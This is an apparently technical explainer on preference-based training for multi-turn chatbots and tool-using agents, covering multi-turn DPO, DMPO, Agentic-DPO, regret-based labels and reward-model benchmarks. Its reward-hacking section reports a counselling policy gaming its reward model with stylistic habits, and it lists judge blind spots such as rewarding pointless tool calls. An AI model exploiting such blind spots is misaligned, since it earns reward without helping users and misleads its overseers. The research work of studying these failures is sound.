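Estimating the gap between two Q-values can take many pairs. In the support example, the Q-values are 0.8 for asking and 0.5 for guessing. The difference between two independent outcomes has a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.41$, so estimating the true gap of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 164 pairs. Giving both branches the same simulated customer can reduce that number, because the two outcomes then share some of their randomness. If every customer helped by the guess would also have been helped by the question, the variance falls to 0.21 and 84 pairs are enough.

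### What a binary label loses

Raters usually report only which result is better, and this breaks the identity. Suppose a coding agent has to free up disk space and can either delete a folder at once or check its contents first. Nine times in ten, deleting at once saves time and ends up 1 point better. The tenth time, it destroys a file the user needed and ends up 9 points worse. The average difference is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$, so the two replies have the same Q-value. Raters who see one continuation of each and follow the Bradley–Terry model will nevertheless prefer deleting at once with probability

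$$0.9\,\sigma(1) + 0.1\,\sigma(-9) \approx 0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.66.$$

A learner that attaches these labels to the two replies will infer a reward gap of about 0.65 in favour of deleting immediately. More labels will only increase its confidence in that gap. If the penalty for losing the file were 20 points, deleting immediately would be 1.1 points worse on average, and raters would still prefer it 66% of the time.

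The logistic function causes this because it flattens at both ends. Once a result is clearly worse, making it much worse hardly changes how often raters reject it. When all the gaps are small, the function is nearly linear, with $\sigma(D) \approx \tfrac12 + D/4$, so the share of votes closely follows the average gap. Binary labels also put replies in the right order when every conversation either succeeds or fails, as in the support example. They mislead when one reply usually wins by a little but occasionally loses by a lot, as a risky shortcut tends to do.

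One remedy is to record how much better one result is than the other, if raters or an automatic scorer can measure this reliably. Another is to compare the average result of several continuations of each reply. With ten continuations per reply, raters' preference for deleting at once would fall from 66% to 51%. An automatic scorer can do that easily, but a person would have to read twenty transcripts to produce one label.

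A third remedy is to train the reward model on the complete continuations and average its scores afterwards. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the reward model can learn separate values for a lost file and for saved time, and the average recovers the Q-values. Direct comparisons between the two results reveal little about the size of the gap between them, because the better one wins about 99.99% of the time with a gap of 9 and practically always with a gap of 20. The data need to include results of intermediate quality, so that the reward model can add up several smaller gaps.

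### Do people judge results or decisions?

So far, raters who see a continuation have judged the result. They could instead judge whether the assistant made good decisions, without penalizing it for bad luck. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people's choices are better described as judgments of decisions than of results.

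Their proposal concerns *segments*, which are stretches of a trajectory. The usual assumption is that raters compare *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected within each segment. Knox and colleagues replace it with *regret*, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best available ones. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected final result from history $s$ under the best possible policy, and let $Q^*(s,y)$ be the expected final result of giving reply $y$ and then following that policy. The *optimal advantage* is

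$$A^*(s,y) = Q^*(s,y) - V^*(s),$$

which is zero for the best reply and negative for any other. Regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed, and the probability that a rater prefers segment $\tau_1$ to segment $\tau_2$ becomes

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{(s,y)\in\tau_1} A^*(s,y) - \sum_{(s,y)\in\tau_2} A^*(s,y)\Big).$$

In one example, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends, while in another clip a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has collected more reward so far, because the scrape lowers the second car's reward. Ranking the clips by regret puts the second one first, and most people would probably prefer it too.

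The two accounts also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action pays 0, and a gamble has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is the better choice if the win pays 11, since it is then worth 0.5 on average, but the safe action is better if the win pays only 9, which makes the gamble worth −0.5. Raters who consistently rank results will put the win first, the safe action second and the loss last in both cases, so we cannot tell from their labels which action is better. Raters who judge decisions will prefer the gamble in the first case, even when it loses, and the safe action in the second. The two accounts agree when segments start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Conversations rarely meet the last condition because users are unpredictable.

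What a reward model learns depends on whether raters' labels reflect regret or only immediate reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that if labels on single replies reflect regret, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage $A^*$ rather than a reward. Choosing the highest-scoring reply in each history is then the best long-term strategy, because the advantage already accounts for future rewards. This would justify the usual practice of training a chatbot one reply at a time. If the labels reflect only immediate reward, that practice ignores later rewards, and the developer should add up the rewards over the conversation.

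Summing a learned function over turns can do harm if the function is really an advantage. The learner obtains $A^*(s,y) + f(s)$, with the same unknown offset $f$ as before, and the sum includes that offset at every turn. If $f$ is 0.2 everywhere, the policy gains by prolonging the conversation, and if it is −0.2, by ending early. Knox and colleagues observed this bias in 90 small grid worlds, using artificial preferences based on regret. In 75 of 1,080 runs, treating the learned function as a reward performed differently from choosing the highest-scoring action. In 73 of those 75, the difference was in the direction they had predicted from whether the agent could collect a positive score by moving in a loop. Adding steps worth zero after the end of each episode reduced the bias but did not remove it.

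The evidence about real people comes from a delivery game in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared short routes across a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and running into a sheep lost 50. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and reward functions fitted with it led to policies that suited people's preferences better. The game involved no chance, however, so the study doesn't show whether people forgive bad luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the result or the decision, and that training or the rating interface can influence which they judge. Rating instructions should therefore specify one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the standard way of fine-tuning language models can be derived by assuming either partial return or regret, so the training method won't settle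 which one raters should use.

Regret also has a weakness as a guide to training, because it credits a clarifying question with what an ideal assistant would do with the answer. If the assistant in training uses answers badly, raters who judge by regret will favour a question that leads to a worse outcome than another reply would. Raters also need to recognise good decisions, which is harder in subjects they don't know well.

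### Building pairs for agents

Tool-using agents make continuations from a shared history practical, because a developer can often save and restore the software they work in. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, used this to train a 30-billion-parameter model. They had already fine-tuned it on 30,395 successful runs, and then collected comparisons in these steps:

1. The model works through a task in a synthetic software environment, and the system saves the environment's state at several decision points.
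2. At each saved point, the model proposes alternatives to the action it took.
3. The system restores the saved state before trying each alternative, and the same model continues to the end, always choosing its most probable next token.
4. A program checks whether the final state meets the task's requirements and marks the run as a success or a failure.
5. Where one action led to success and another to failure, the two actions become a preference pair. DPO trains only on those actions and not on the continuations.

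This produced 1,150 pairs. Training on them raised the model's score from 85.1 to 88.2 on τ²-bench (customer-service tasks), from 60.6 to 62.8 on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4 (function calling) and from 52.8 to 56.2 on MCP-Atlas (tasks across many kinds of tools). The gains are modest, though the dataset is small. MCP-Atlas was scored on 89 tasks, so the 3.4-point gain is three more tasks solved. Yuan and colleagues did not test their pairs against an equal number of whole-run comparisons, so it is unclear how much the shared starting point contributed.

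Always choosing the most probable token removes most of the randomness from a continuation, so one run per action can be enough if the environment is predictable. But the label then describes the model when it chooses tokens this way, and a deployed agent that samples its actions may behave differently. Marking runs only as successes or failures also hides how serious a failure is. An agent that fails to find a customer's record and an agent that deletes it would both score zero, unless someone writes a separate check for the deletion.

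Sometimes the developer has two complete runs and wants to learn from their individual steps, which may not line up. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate phone apps. People carried out each of 151 tasks twice, once as a user who puts privacy first and once as one who puts convenience first. Both runs completed the task, so the preferred run depends on the user. The privacy-first runs often contained extra steps, such as refusing a permission or logging out at the end.

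Lin and colleagues find the point where the two runs diverge and insert "no action" placeholders into the shorter one until the lengths match. They then apply a DPO-style loss to each pair of aligned steps, giving more weight to steps that matter more for privacy. A gate drops any pair in which the preferred run has only a placeholder. Without the gate, the model would learn to prefer doing nothing wherever the rejected run had more steps. The loss still applies when the placeholder is in the rejected run, so the model learns that logging out was better than not doing so.

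On a 3-billion-parameter model, a score for matching the user's privacy preference rose from 31.9 with ordinary DPO to 46.2 with weighting and the gate combined. Weighting alone gave 38.9 and the gate alone 35.5. The share of tasks on which the model behaved recognisably differently for the two kinds of user rose from 59.3% to 66.7%, which is consistent with a gain of two tasks in a test set of 27. The untrained model scored 40.7 for matching preferences, higher than with any training method except the combined one, mainly because it took the convenient route by default.

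The alignment also has a theoretical problem, because DPO's normalising term cancels only for responses to the same prompt. After two phone runs diverge, step 12 of one and step 12 of the other respond to different screens, yet the loss treats them as alternatives in the same context. Only the step where the runs diverge compares different responses to the same context. Davinci-Tool avoids the problem by training on that step alone, but it therefore ignores anything the agent could learn from later steps.

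### Can reward models judge long trajectories?

When training covers whole conversations or agent runs, the reward model has to score histories that the policy wrote, including any detours and mistakes. Plan-RewardBench, introduced in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tests this ability on 1,171 pairs of agent runs. Both runs in a pair attempt the same task with the same tools. The tasks involve planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and noticing when the tools are unsuitable or unavailable.

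About 70% of the runs are unaltered attempts by various models. The rest contain planted faults, including small edits that leave the record of tool calls intact but make the agent's text wrong or careless. Three language models scored each run, and the developers discarded cases that stayed ambiguous. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety.

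The best evaluator, Qwen-Plus, picked the right run 70.0% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. A 70-billion-parameter reward model came close at 69.2%. On safety, GPT-5 reached 84.8%, while the reward models that output a single score managed only 49% to 59%. Accuracy held up below about 4,000 tokens and fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. Judges that compare two runs side by side declined fastest, probably because they have to read both at once. Newer models may well do better, but several of the errors follow patterns that a policy could exploit:

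- Judges often favoured runs with unnecessary tool calls over direct answers.
- When a user changed a request midway, weaker judges rewarded agents for completing the original plan.
- Judges gave credit for retrying after an error even when the agent repeated exactly the call that had failed.
- In long conversations, they often overlooked a safety violation at the end if the earlier turns had gone well.

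A policy trained against such a judge could raise its score by making pointless tool calls.

The training data may be part of the difficulty. Widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single exchanges, or of conversations that differ only in the last reply. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates pairs of conversations that differ in more than the last reply. It takes the opening turns of an existing conversation and has Gemini 1.5 Pro play both the user and the assistant for up to five more turns, in two branches. In the branch intended as the rejected example, a hidden prompt makes the assistant invent a slightly different request at each turn and answer that one well, so its replies read smoothly but repeatedly fail to address what the user asked.

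Li and colleagues trained one reward model on about 73,000 ordinary pairs and a second on the same pairs plus 31,000 synthetic ones. They then used each model to choose an assistant's replies over three turns, picking the best of two, four or eight candidates at every turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations produced with the second model, and that model's lead generally grew with the number of candidates. The second model also scored higher on RewardBench, a test made up mainly of single replies, with 87.2% accuracy compared with 85.7% for the first.

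The same model generated the synthetic data and judged the conversations, which may make the method look better than it is. The losing branches also contain only one kind of fault, answering the wrong question, and an assistant told to make that mistake may not behave like a policy that makes mistakes on its own. Picking the best of eight replies is a weak test of a reward model compared with reinforcement learning, which can exploit the reward model's errors over hundreds of updates.

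### When the policy exploits the reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) applied that stronger pressure to a counselling chatbot. They trained a reward model on the preferences of clinical psychologists, then trained a policy against it for 200 steps. They tracked the policy's performance on MindEval, a separate benchmark in which a language model rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6.

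They first trained the policy to write single replies to stored conversation histories. The reward model's score kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The policy also learned to ask several questions at once and to offer the patient a menu of options. The reward model scored only one reply at a time, and none of these habits is a serious fault in a single reply.

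In the multi-turn experiment, MindEval scores again rose at first and then declined while the reward model's scores kept rising. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average of those scores was the reward for the whole conversation. Scoring replies in context might have corrected the earlier problem, because the reward model could penalize a repeated habit, such as beginning four replies in a row with "Okay". But several habits from the first experiment returned, including the stacked questions and the menus.

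The unknown offset may have contributed. In single-reply training, the algorithm compares a group of replies to one history, so any offset $f(s)$ cancels. In the multi-turn version, the conversations in a group share only their starting point, so their histories differ from the second reply onwards and the average includes whatever offsets the reward model gives those histories. A policy could then increase its reward by steering towards histories with high offsets. Baldo and colleagues did not test for this, and exploitation of style alone could explain their result.

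Their remedy, Dynalize, looks for new habits during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent replies or conversations, with their scores, and may write one new penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. Another model checks all later output for the listed habits, and each one it finds subtracts 0.5 points. In single-reply training, the final MindEval score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 without the penalties, and two other judge models also rated the penalised policy higher. In multi-turn training, MindEval scores stayed high to the end. The method can only penalise habits that have already appeared and that the second model detects.

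Correcting the reward model did not solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred reply avoided the habits Dynalize had found, added them to the roughly 30,000 original training samples, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy against it, MindEval scores again rose and then fell, and most of the habits behind the decline were new.

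## Training on a fixed set of logged conversations

DPO can learn from logs without a separate reward model or new conversations. A developer collects conversations once, pairs better ones with worse ones, and trains on the pairs. But the DPO loss compares two replies to the same prompt, and two logged conversations usually share only their opening message.

### Training only the last reply

The shortcut of cutting each conversation just before its last reply lets a developer use the single-turn DPO loss unchanged, as long as the data contain two replies to the same history. The policy then maximises

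$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\mathrm{log}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s)}\, r(s,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $d^{\mathrm{log}}$ is the distribution of histories in the log. This is a sound objective for a narrow problem, which is how to write a good final reply to a history that the logging policy produced. The earlier replies are part of the prompt, so the loss gives the model no reason to change them.

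In the support example, the reference policy asks a question half the time and solves 65% of problems. Suppose last-reply training improves its use of customers' answers, so that asking leads to a solution 90% of the time instead of 80%. It now solves $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 70\%$ of problems. Asking now works much better than guessing, but the policy still asks only half the time because no training pair compares asking with guessing.

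A developer could instead cut each conversation at every turn and train the model on all the replies. Each cut would then need its own pair of replies and a label that accounts for what happens later in the conversation. The histories would still come from the logging policy.

### DPO for whole trajectories

Trajectory-level DPO compares complete conversations, so one preference can affect every reply in them. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work out when this is justified. They start from the usual objective, with the penalty now applied at every turn:

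$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[r(\tau) - \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is the whole trajectory. Let $V_h(s)$ be the best value of this objective from context $s$ onwards, including penalties. Let $Q_h(s,y)$ be the value of giving reply $y$ and then continuing optimally. At the last turn, $Q_H$ is simply the reward. At earlier turns, it averages over what the user or tool might send back:

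$$Q_h(s_h,y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{h+1} \sim T}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\big].$$

The optimal policy at each turn has the same form as for a single reply, with $Q_h$ in place of the reward and $V_h$ in place of $\beta \log Z$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s)\,e^{(Q_h(s,y)-V_h(s))/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q_h(s,y) = V_h(s) + \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid s)}.$$

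Now follow one conversation from start to finish. After each reply, the user or tool sends something that may be better or worse than expected. Call the difference $\xi$:

$$\xi_{h+1} = V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h, y_h\big].$$

The value at turn $h+1$ is therefore the value at turn $h$, plus the scaled log-ratio for the policy's reply, plus $\xi_{h+1}$. Adding up all the turns gives

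$$r(\tau) = V_1(x_1) + \beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h\mid s_h)} + \sum_{h=2}^{H}\xi_h.$$

Two conversations with the same opening message have the same starting value $V_1(x_1)$, which cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. If every $\xi_h$ is zero, only the log-ratios remain, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau^w,\tau^l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{h}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h^w\mid s_h^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h^w\mid s_h^w)} - \beta\sum_{h}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h^l\mid s_h^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h^l\mid s_h^l)}\right)\right].$$

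Xiong and colleagues call this method multi-turn DPO. The $\xi$ terms vanish if the history and the model's reply completely determine what the model receives next, as they do when it runs most Python programs. The terms remain when the model is interacting with a human user or a live search engine.

### Credit for luck

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) derives the same loss more quickly, without considering luck, by treating the whole trajectory as one long response. The solution is then $\pi^*(\tau\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid x)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$. This formula raises the probability of every successful trajectory, including those that succeeded only because a search happened to return the right page. A policy can change its own replies but not how often a given search succeeds, so with unpredictable tools there may be no policy that matches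 the formula.

In the disk-space example from the previous section, deleting the folder at once and checking it first were worth the same on average, but raters who compared results preferred immediate deletion 66% of the time. If $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy picks each option half the time, the optimal policy does the same. Trajectory-level DPO can fit the raters' choices only by changing the log-ratios, so the trained agent deletes at once 66% of the time instead of half the time.

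The $\xi$ missing from the loss is +1 when the folder held nothing important and −9 when it held a needed file. If the loss included it, a log-ratio difference of zero would predict the raters' choices exactly in both cases, and the agent would stay at 50%.

Luck also accumulates over the turns of a run. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the sum of the $\xi$ terms is no larger than four times the square root of their total variance. If each turn is about equally unpredictable, a forty-turn run therefore has roughly twice the typical luck of a ten-turn run. They suggest training a second network to estimate $V$ and adding the estimated luck to the loss as a margin, but leave this to future work. This approach would also bring back much of the reinforcement learning machinery that DPO was meant to avoid.

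Even without luck, the loss raises the probability of every reply in the winning run by the same rule, so it reinforces a wasted search in the same way as the step that solved the task. *RTPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, describes the same difficulty with trajectory-level rewards, which mix the effect of one turn with the effects of the state before it and the randomness after it. Enough data can average this out, since wasted searches also appear in failed runs.

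Truong and colleagues try to assign credit more precisely by matching steps in the two runs that have similar actions, tools and memory, and then comparing them. But the matched steps still have different contexts, so $V$ does not cancel between them. The aligned phone runs in the previous section had the same problem.

### Masking text the policy did not write

The sums in the loss include only the policy's own replies. A trajectory's probability also depends on how users and tools respond, but the probabilities of those responses are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio.

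A training script can easily get this wrong, because a language model assigns a probability to every token in a transcript, whoever wrote it. If the script scores the whole transcript, the model can reduce its loss by getting better at predicting tool output in winning runs and worse at predicting it in losing ones, neither of which improves its decisions. Developers therefore *mask* these tokens, keeping them as context but leaving them out of the loss. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), on training agents over many turns, follows the same rule.

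Xiong and colleagues measured the difference on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that solved mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Masking raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points on both GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the harder MATH benchmark. Gemma-1.1 7B, for example, rose from 81.7 to 83.9 on GSM8K and from 48.9 to 51.2 on MATH. The researchers point out that badly written code can produce long, strange error messages, and that learning to predict them can damage a model's reasoning. Both training versions used three rounds of fresh attempts, so the gain from masking on a single fixed dataset could differ.

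### DMPO and early turns

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, take another route to a loss without normalising terms. Their method, DMPO, changes what the penalty measures. Instead of comparing the two policies' replies within each context, it compares their *occupancy measures*. The occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,y)$ is the share of turns on which policy $\pi$ is in context $s$ and gives reply $y$, with each turn counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The objective becomes

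$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)\sim d^\pi}\big[r(s,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big), \qquad\text{with solution}\qquad d^*(s,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,y)\,e^{r(s,y)/\beta}.$$

Here, the constant $Z$ is the same in every context. Each turn's reward contains one copy of $\beta\log Z$, so these terms cancel when comparing two runs of equal length. To compare runs of different lengths, Shi and colleagues divide the discounted reward of each $H$-turn run by $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}$, which turns the total into a weighted average, so the constant cancels regardless of length.

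The frequency of a context depends on all the replies that led to it, so the first reply's log-ratio appears at every turn, the second reply's at every turn but the first, and so on. Collecting these terms gives the multi-turn DPO loss with a weight on each turn:

$$\phi(h,H) = \frac{\gamma^{h-1}\big(1-\gamma^{H-h+1}\big)}{1-\gamma^{H}}.$$

In a five-turn run with $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights are 1, 0.48, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. With $\gamma$ close to 1, they are about 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 trains only the first reply.

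The derivation has gaps. Averaging assumes that raters judge reward per turn, but they may compare final results instead. The formula for $d^*$ also sets the frequency of each context and reply separately, which a policy can't do because it reaches every later context through an earlier one and a response it doesn't control. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum may be unattainable and call their loss a good approximation. DMPO doesn't remove the effect of luck either. The disk-space agent would still delete at once 66% of the time, because the first reply always has a weight of 1.

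The main argument for DMPO is theoretical, and its measured gains were small. It was tested on online shopping, science experiments and household tasks, with expert runs as winners and runs by the fine-tuned starting model as losers. When the losing runs included repeated actions and meaningless text, DMPO beat ordinary DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. In its worst comparison, on household tasks, it scored 0.041 lower than DPO. With the faulty runs removed, it beat an iterative form of trajectory-level DPO by 0.039 on familiar science tasks and by less than 0.01 on the other two tests.

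DMPO is still in use. In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a 4-billion-parameter agent that uses the command line. They ran the agent twice in each of 602 synthetic environments and kept the pairs in which one run passed more checks than the other. They report further improvement on two benchmarks, which suggests that even a few hundred pairs can help when programs score the runs.

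### Correcting mistakes in expert contexts

Multi-turn DPO and DMPO compare runs that soon diverge. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, avoid this by comparing single actions in the same context. They start from expert runs and apply the following steps to each decision:

1. The current model, or student, reads the expert's history and proposes four possible next actions.
2. The method discards any proposal that is invalid or makes the same decision as the expert.
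3. It takes the remaining proposal that the student considers most probable and marks it as the rejected action. The expert's action is the preferred one.
4. A DPO-style loss trains the student on this pair, and an extra term keeps rewarding it for imitating the expert.

Training never executes the proposed actions, so it needs no live environment. The two actions share a context, so $V$ cancels exactly and chance events later in the conversation can't affect the label. But the method assumes that the expert is right whenever the student disagrees. If an order can be found by the customer's name or email address, and the expert used the name, the student learns that searching by email is a mistake.

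On the retail tasks of τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer, a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 21.7% of the time after ordinary imitation and 41.4% after Agentic-DPO. It reached 40.0% after GRPO, a form of online reinforcement learning that runs several attempts at a task and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Each Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an imitation step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO.

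Chen and Yuille also rewrite the same decisions in several formats, so that the model doesn't confuse a good choice with a particular way of writing it. This accounts for part of the method's gain on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, where a 2-billion-parameter model scored 57.1% after plain imitation, 83.4% after imitation with rewritten formats and 90.9% with the full method. On τ-bench, rewriting alone raised the 9-billion-parameter model only from 21.7% to 23.8%, so the comparison with the student's own mistakes accounts for most of the method's gain there.

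All these methods leave some context shift:

| Method | Histories in the data | Context shift that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Last-reply training | Histories from the logging policy | The policy never practises on histories that contain its own earlier replies |
| Multi-turn DPO on a fixed log | Complete runs from whichever model produced the log | Small at first if the policy's starting version produced the runs, but larger as training changes the policy |
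| DMPO, as Shi and colleagues tested it | Good runs by experts and worse runs by the starting model | The model's own mistakes appear only in runs it should avoid, so no good example shows how to recover |
| Agentic-DPO | Expert histories, some with an added error that has already been corrected | The policy never sees what happens one step after its own mistake |

The losing runs in DMPO's data may contain sensible attempts at recovery. DMPO's loss function lowers the probability of every reply in a losing run, so it can make those attempts less likely along with the original mistake.

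### Coverage

How much context shift matters depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the data contain the contexts and responses that the new policy would produce. Coverage shrinks quickly as conversations get longer. Suppose the best policy makes a particular choice at each of eight turns. If the logging policy makes each choice half the time, about 39 of 10,000 logged conversations will contain all eight choices. If it makes each choice a fifth of the time, the expected number is 0.03.

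A better loss function can't make up for situations missing from the log. If no assistant in a support log ever offered to take control of the customer's screen, the log would be the same whether that offer would solve 95% of problems or 5%. Any training method would therefore produce the same policy in both cases, and that policy would be badly wrong in at least one of them. A model may still guess well if the missing situation resembles others it was trained on, but the guess would then depend on what it had already learned, not on evidence from the log.

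The KL penalty should keep the policy near familiar behaviour, but DPO enforces it only through the responses in the data. Suppose the reference policy gives the winning reply 40% of the time, the losing reply 40%, and other replies 20%. Training could lower the winner to 30% and the loser to 10%. With $\beta = 1$, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.29, because the winner is now three times as likely as the loser. But the other replies, which appear nowhere in the data, have risen from 20% to 60%. In a conversation, those replies lead to histories that are also missing from the data.

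The imitation term in Agentic-DPO guards against this by keeping the expert's action likely. Without the term, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 72.5% on StableToolBench instead of 90.9%. Xiong and colleagues found that adding an imitation term helped less consistently. It raised the GSM8K score of a model that had barely learned to use Python from 57.8 to 61.0, but lowered a well-trained model's score from 83.9 to 81.7. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the well-trained model's attempts, which supplied the data for later rounds.

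Collecting more varied attempts before training can improve the final model. Xiong and colleagues' model found a correct solution to 60% of the training problems with six attempts per problem, 83% with twelve, and 92.5% with thirty. The final GSM8K scores were 82.0, 83.5 and 83.9, so most of the gain came from increasing the attempts from six to twelve. The data should also include realistic failures. *Stability of Preference Alignment for Multi-Turn Control with LLM Policies*, which tested several methods on a grid world and a racing task, found that DPO can make a policy worse when the data contain no valid examples of what to avoid.

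### A strong agent without online training

The limits of a fixed log may matter little if the log is large and well chosen. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue this in *OffSeeker*, using an 8-billion-parameter agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. They generated 66,000 questions, had proprietary models research them, and kept about 33,000 good runs for the agent to imitate. The agent then attempted each question several times, and a language model graded the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four pairs per question, for a total of about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

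The table compares the result with WebExplorer, another 8-billion-parameter agent, which did use online reinforcement learning. Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker after imitation | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
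| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent won on three benchmarks. OffSeeker also slightly outscored WebSailor-32B, a model four times its size, on both BrowseComp tests. These results show that a small agent can be competitive without online training, though online training might still improve it. Among the other systems Zhou and colleagues list, the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH after reinforcement learning, while the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

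OffSeeker is also "offline" only in a narrow sense. The expert runs came from the live web, and the DPO pairs came from the agent's own attempts after imitation. The data therefore matched the contexts the agent produced when DPO began, and covered them better than another model's log would. OffSeeker is good evidence for collecting such data once instead of continually, but it provides little evidence about training on old conversations from a different system.

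Training on logged data saves money, but less than it first appears. In a trial by Zhou and colleagues, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They list OffSeeker's fees as zero because they count only the training itself. The synthetic questions needed about 11 tool calls each, so 33,000 runs would involve roughly 370,000 calls. If all of these were searches, they would cost about $370 at the price Zhou and colleagues assume. However, a developer pays for a dataset only once, and others can reuse it.

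### Long failures and short successes

Training on a log with good coverage can still bias a learner if some runs count more than others. To keep inputs short, many training systems split a run into one row per turn, each containing a shortened history and the reply to it, so runs with more turns supply more rows.

*Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the household game ALFWorld, in which the same model attempted one task twice. It succeeded once, writing 1,663 tokens over 14 turns, and failed once, writing 6,446 tokens over 50 turns. The failure supplies 78.1% of the rows and 79.5% of the tokens. This imbalance is common because failures in ALFWorld often run to the 50-turn limit.

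The split affects both the average that GRPO compares results against and the loss. With success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the average over the two runs is 0.5, but the average over rows is 0.22. The success then looks 0.78 better than average and the failure 0.22 worse. The loss also averages over tokens, which gives the failure about four times the weight of the success. Zhang and colleagues correct the average by taking it over runs, and the loss by giving every run equal weight.

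Multiplying each run's signal by its weight shows how the corrections interact for this pair. The last two columns give success rates on ALFWorld after training models of two sizes with each version:

| Correction | Push towards the success | Push away from the failure | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.17 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Average result only | 0.10 | 0.40 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
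| Weight only | 0.39 | 0.11 | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 82.8% | 81.2% |

Without correction, the two distortions nearly cancel. Correcting only the average makes the push away from the failure four times as strong as the push towards the success, which may explain why performance fell so far. Each success rate comes from one training run, but two further runs of the 3B model also did better with both corrections, averaging 86.3% against 70.3% with neither. On the shopping task WebShop, where failures aren't reliably longer, both corrections together raised the smaller model's success rate from 65.6% to 70.3% but lowered the larger one's from 64.8% to 57.0%.

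A developer can also split each run into rows and still control how much the run counts. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by dividing each run's contribution by its number of turns.

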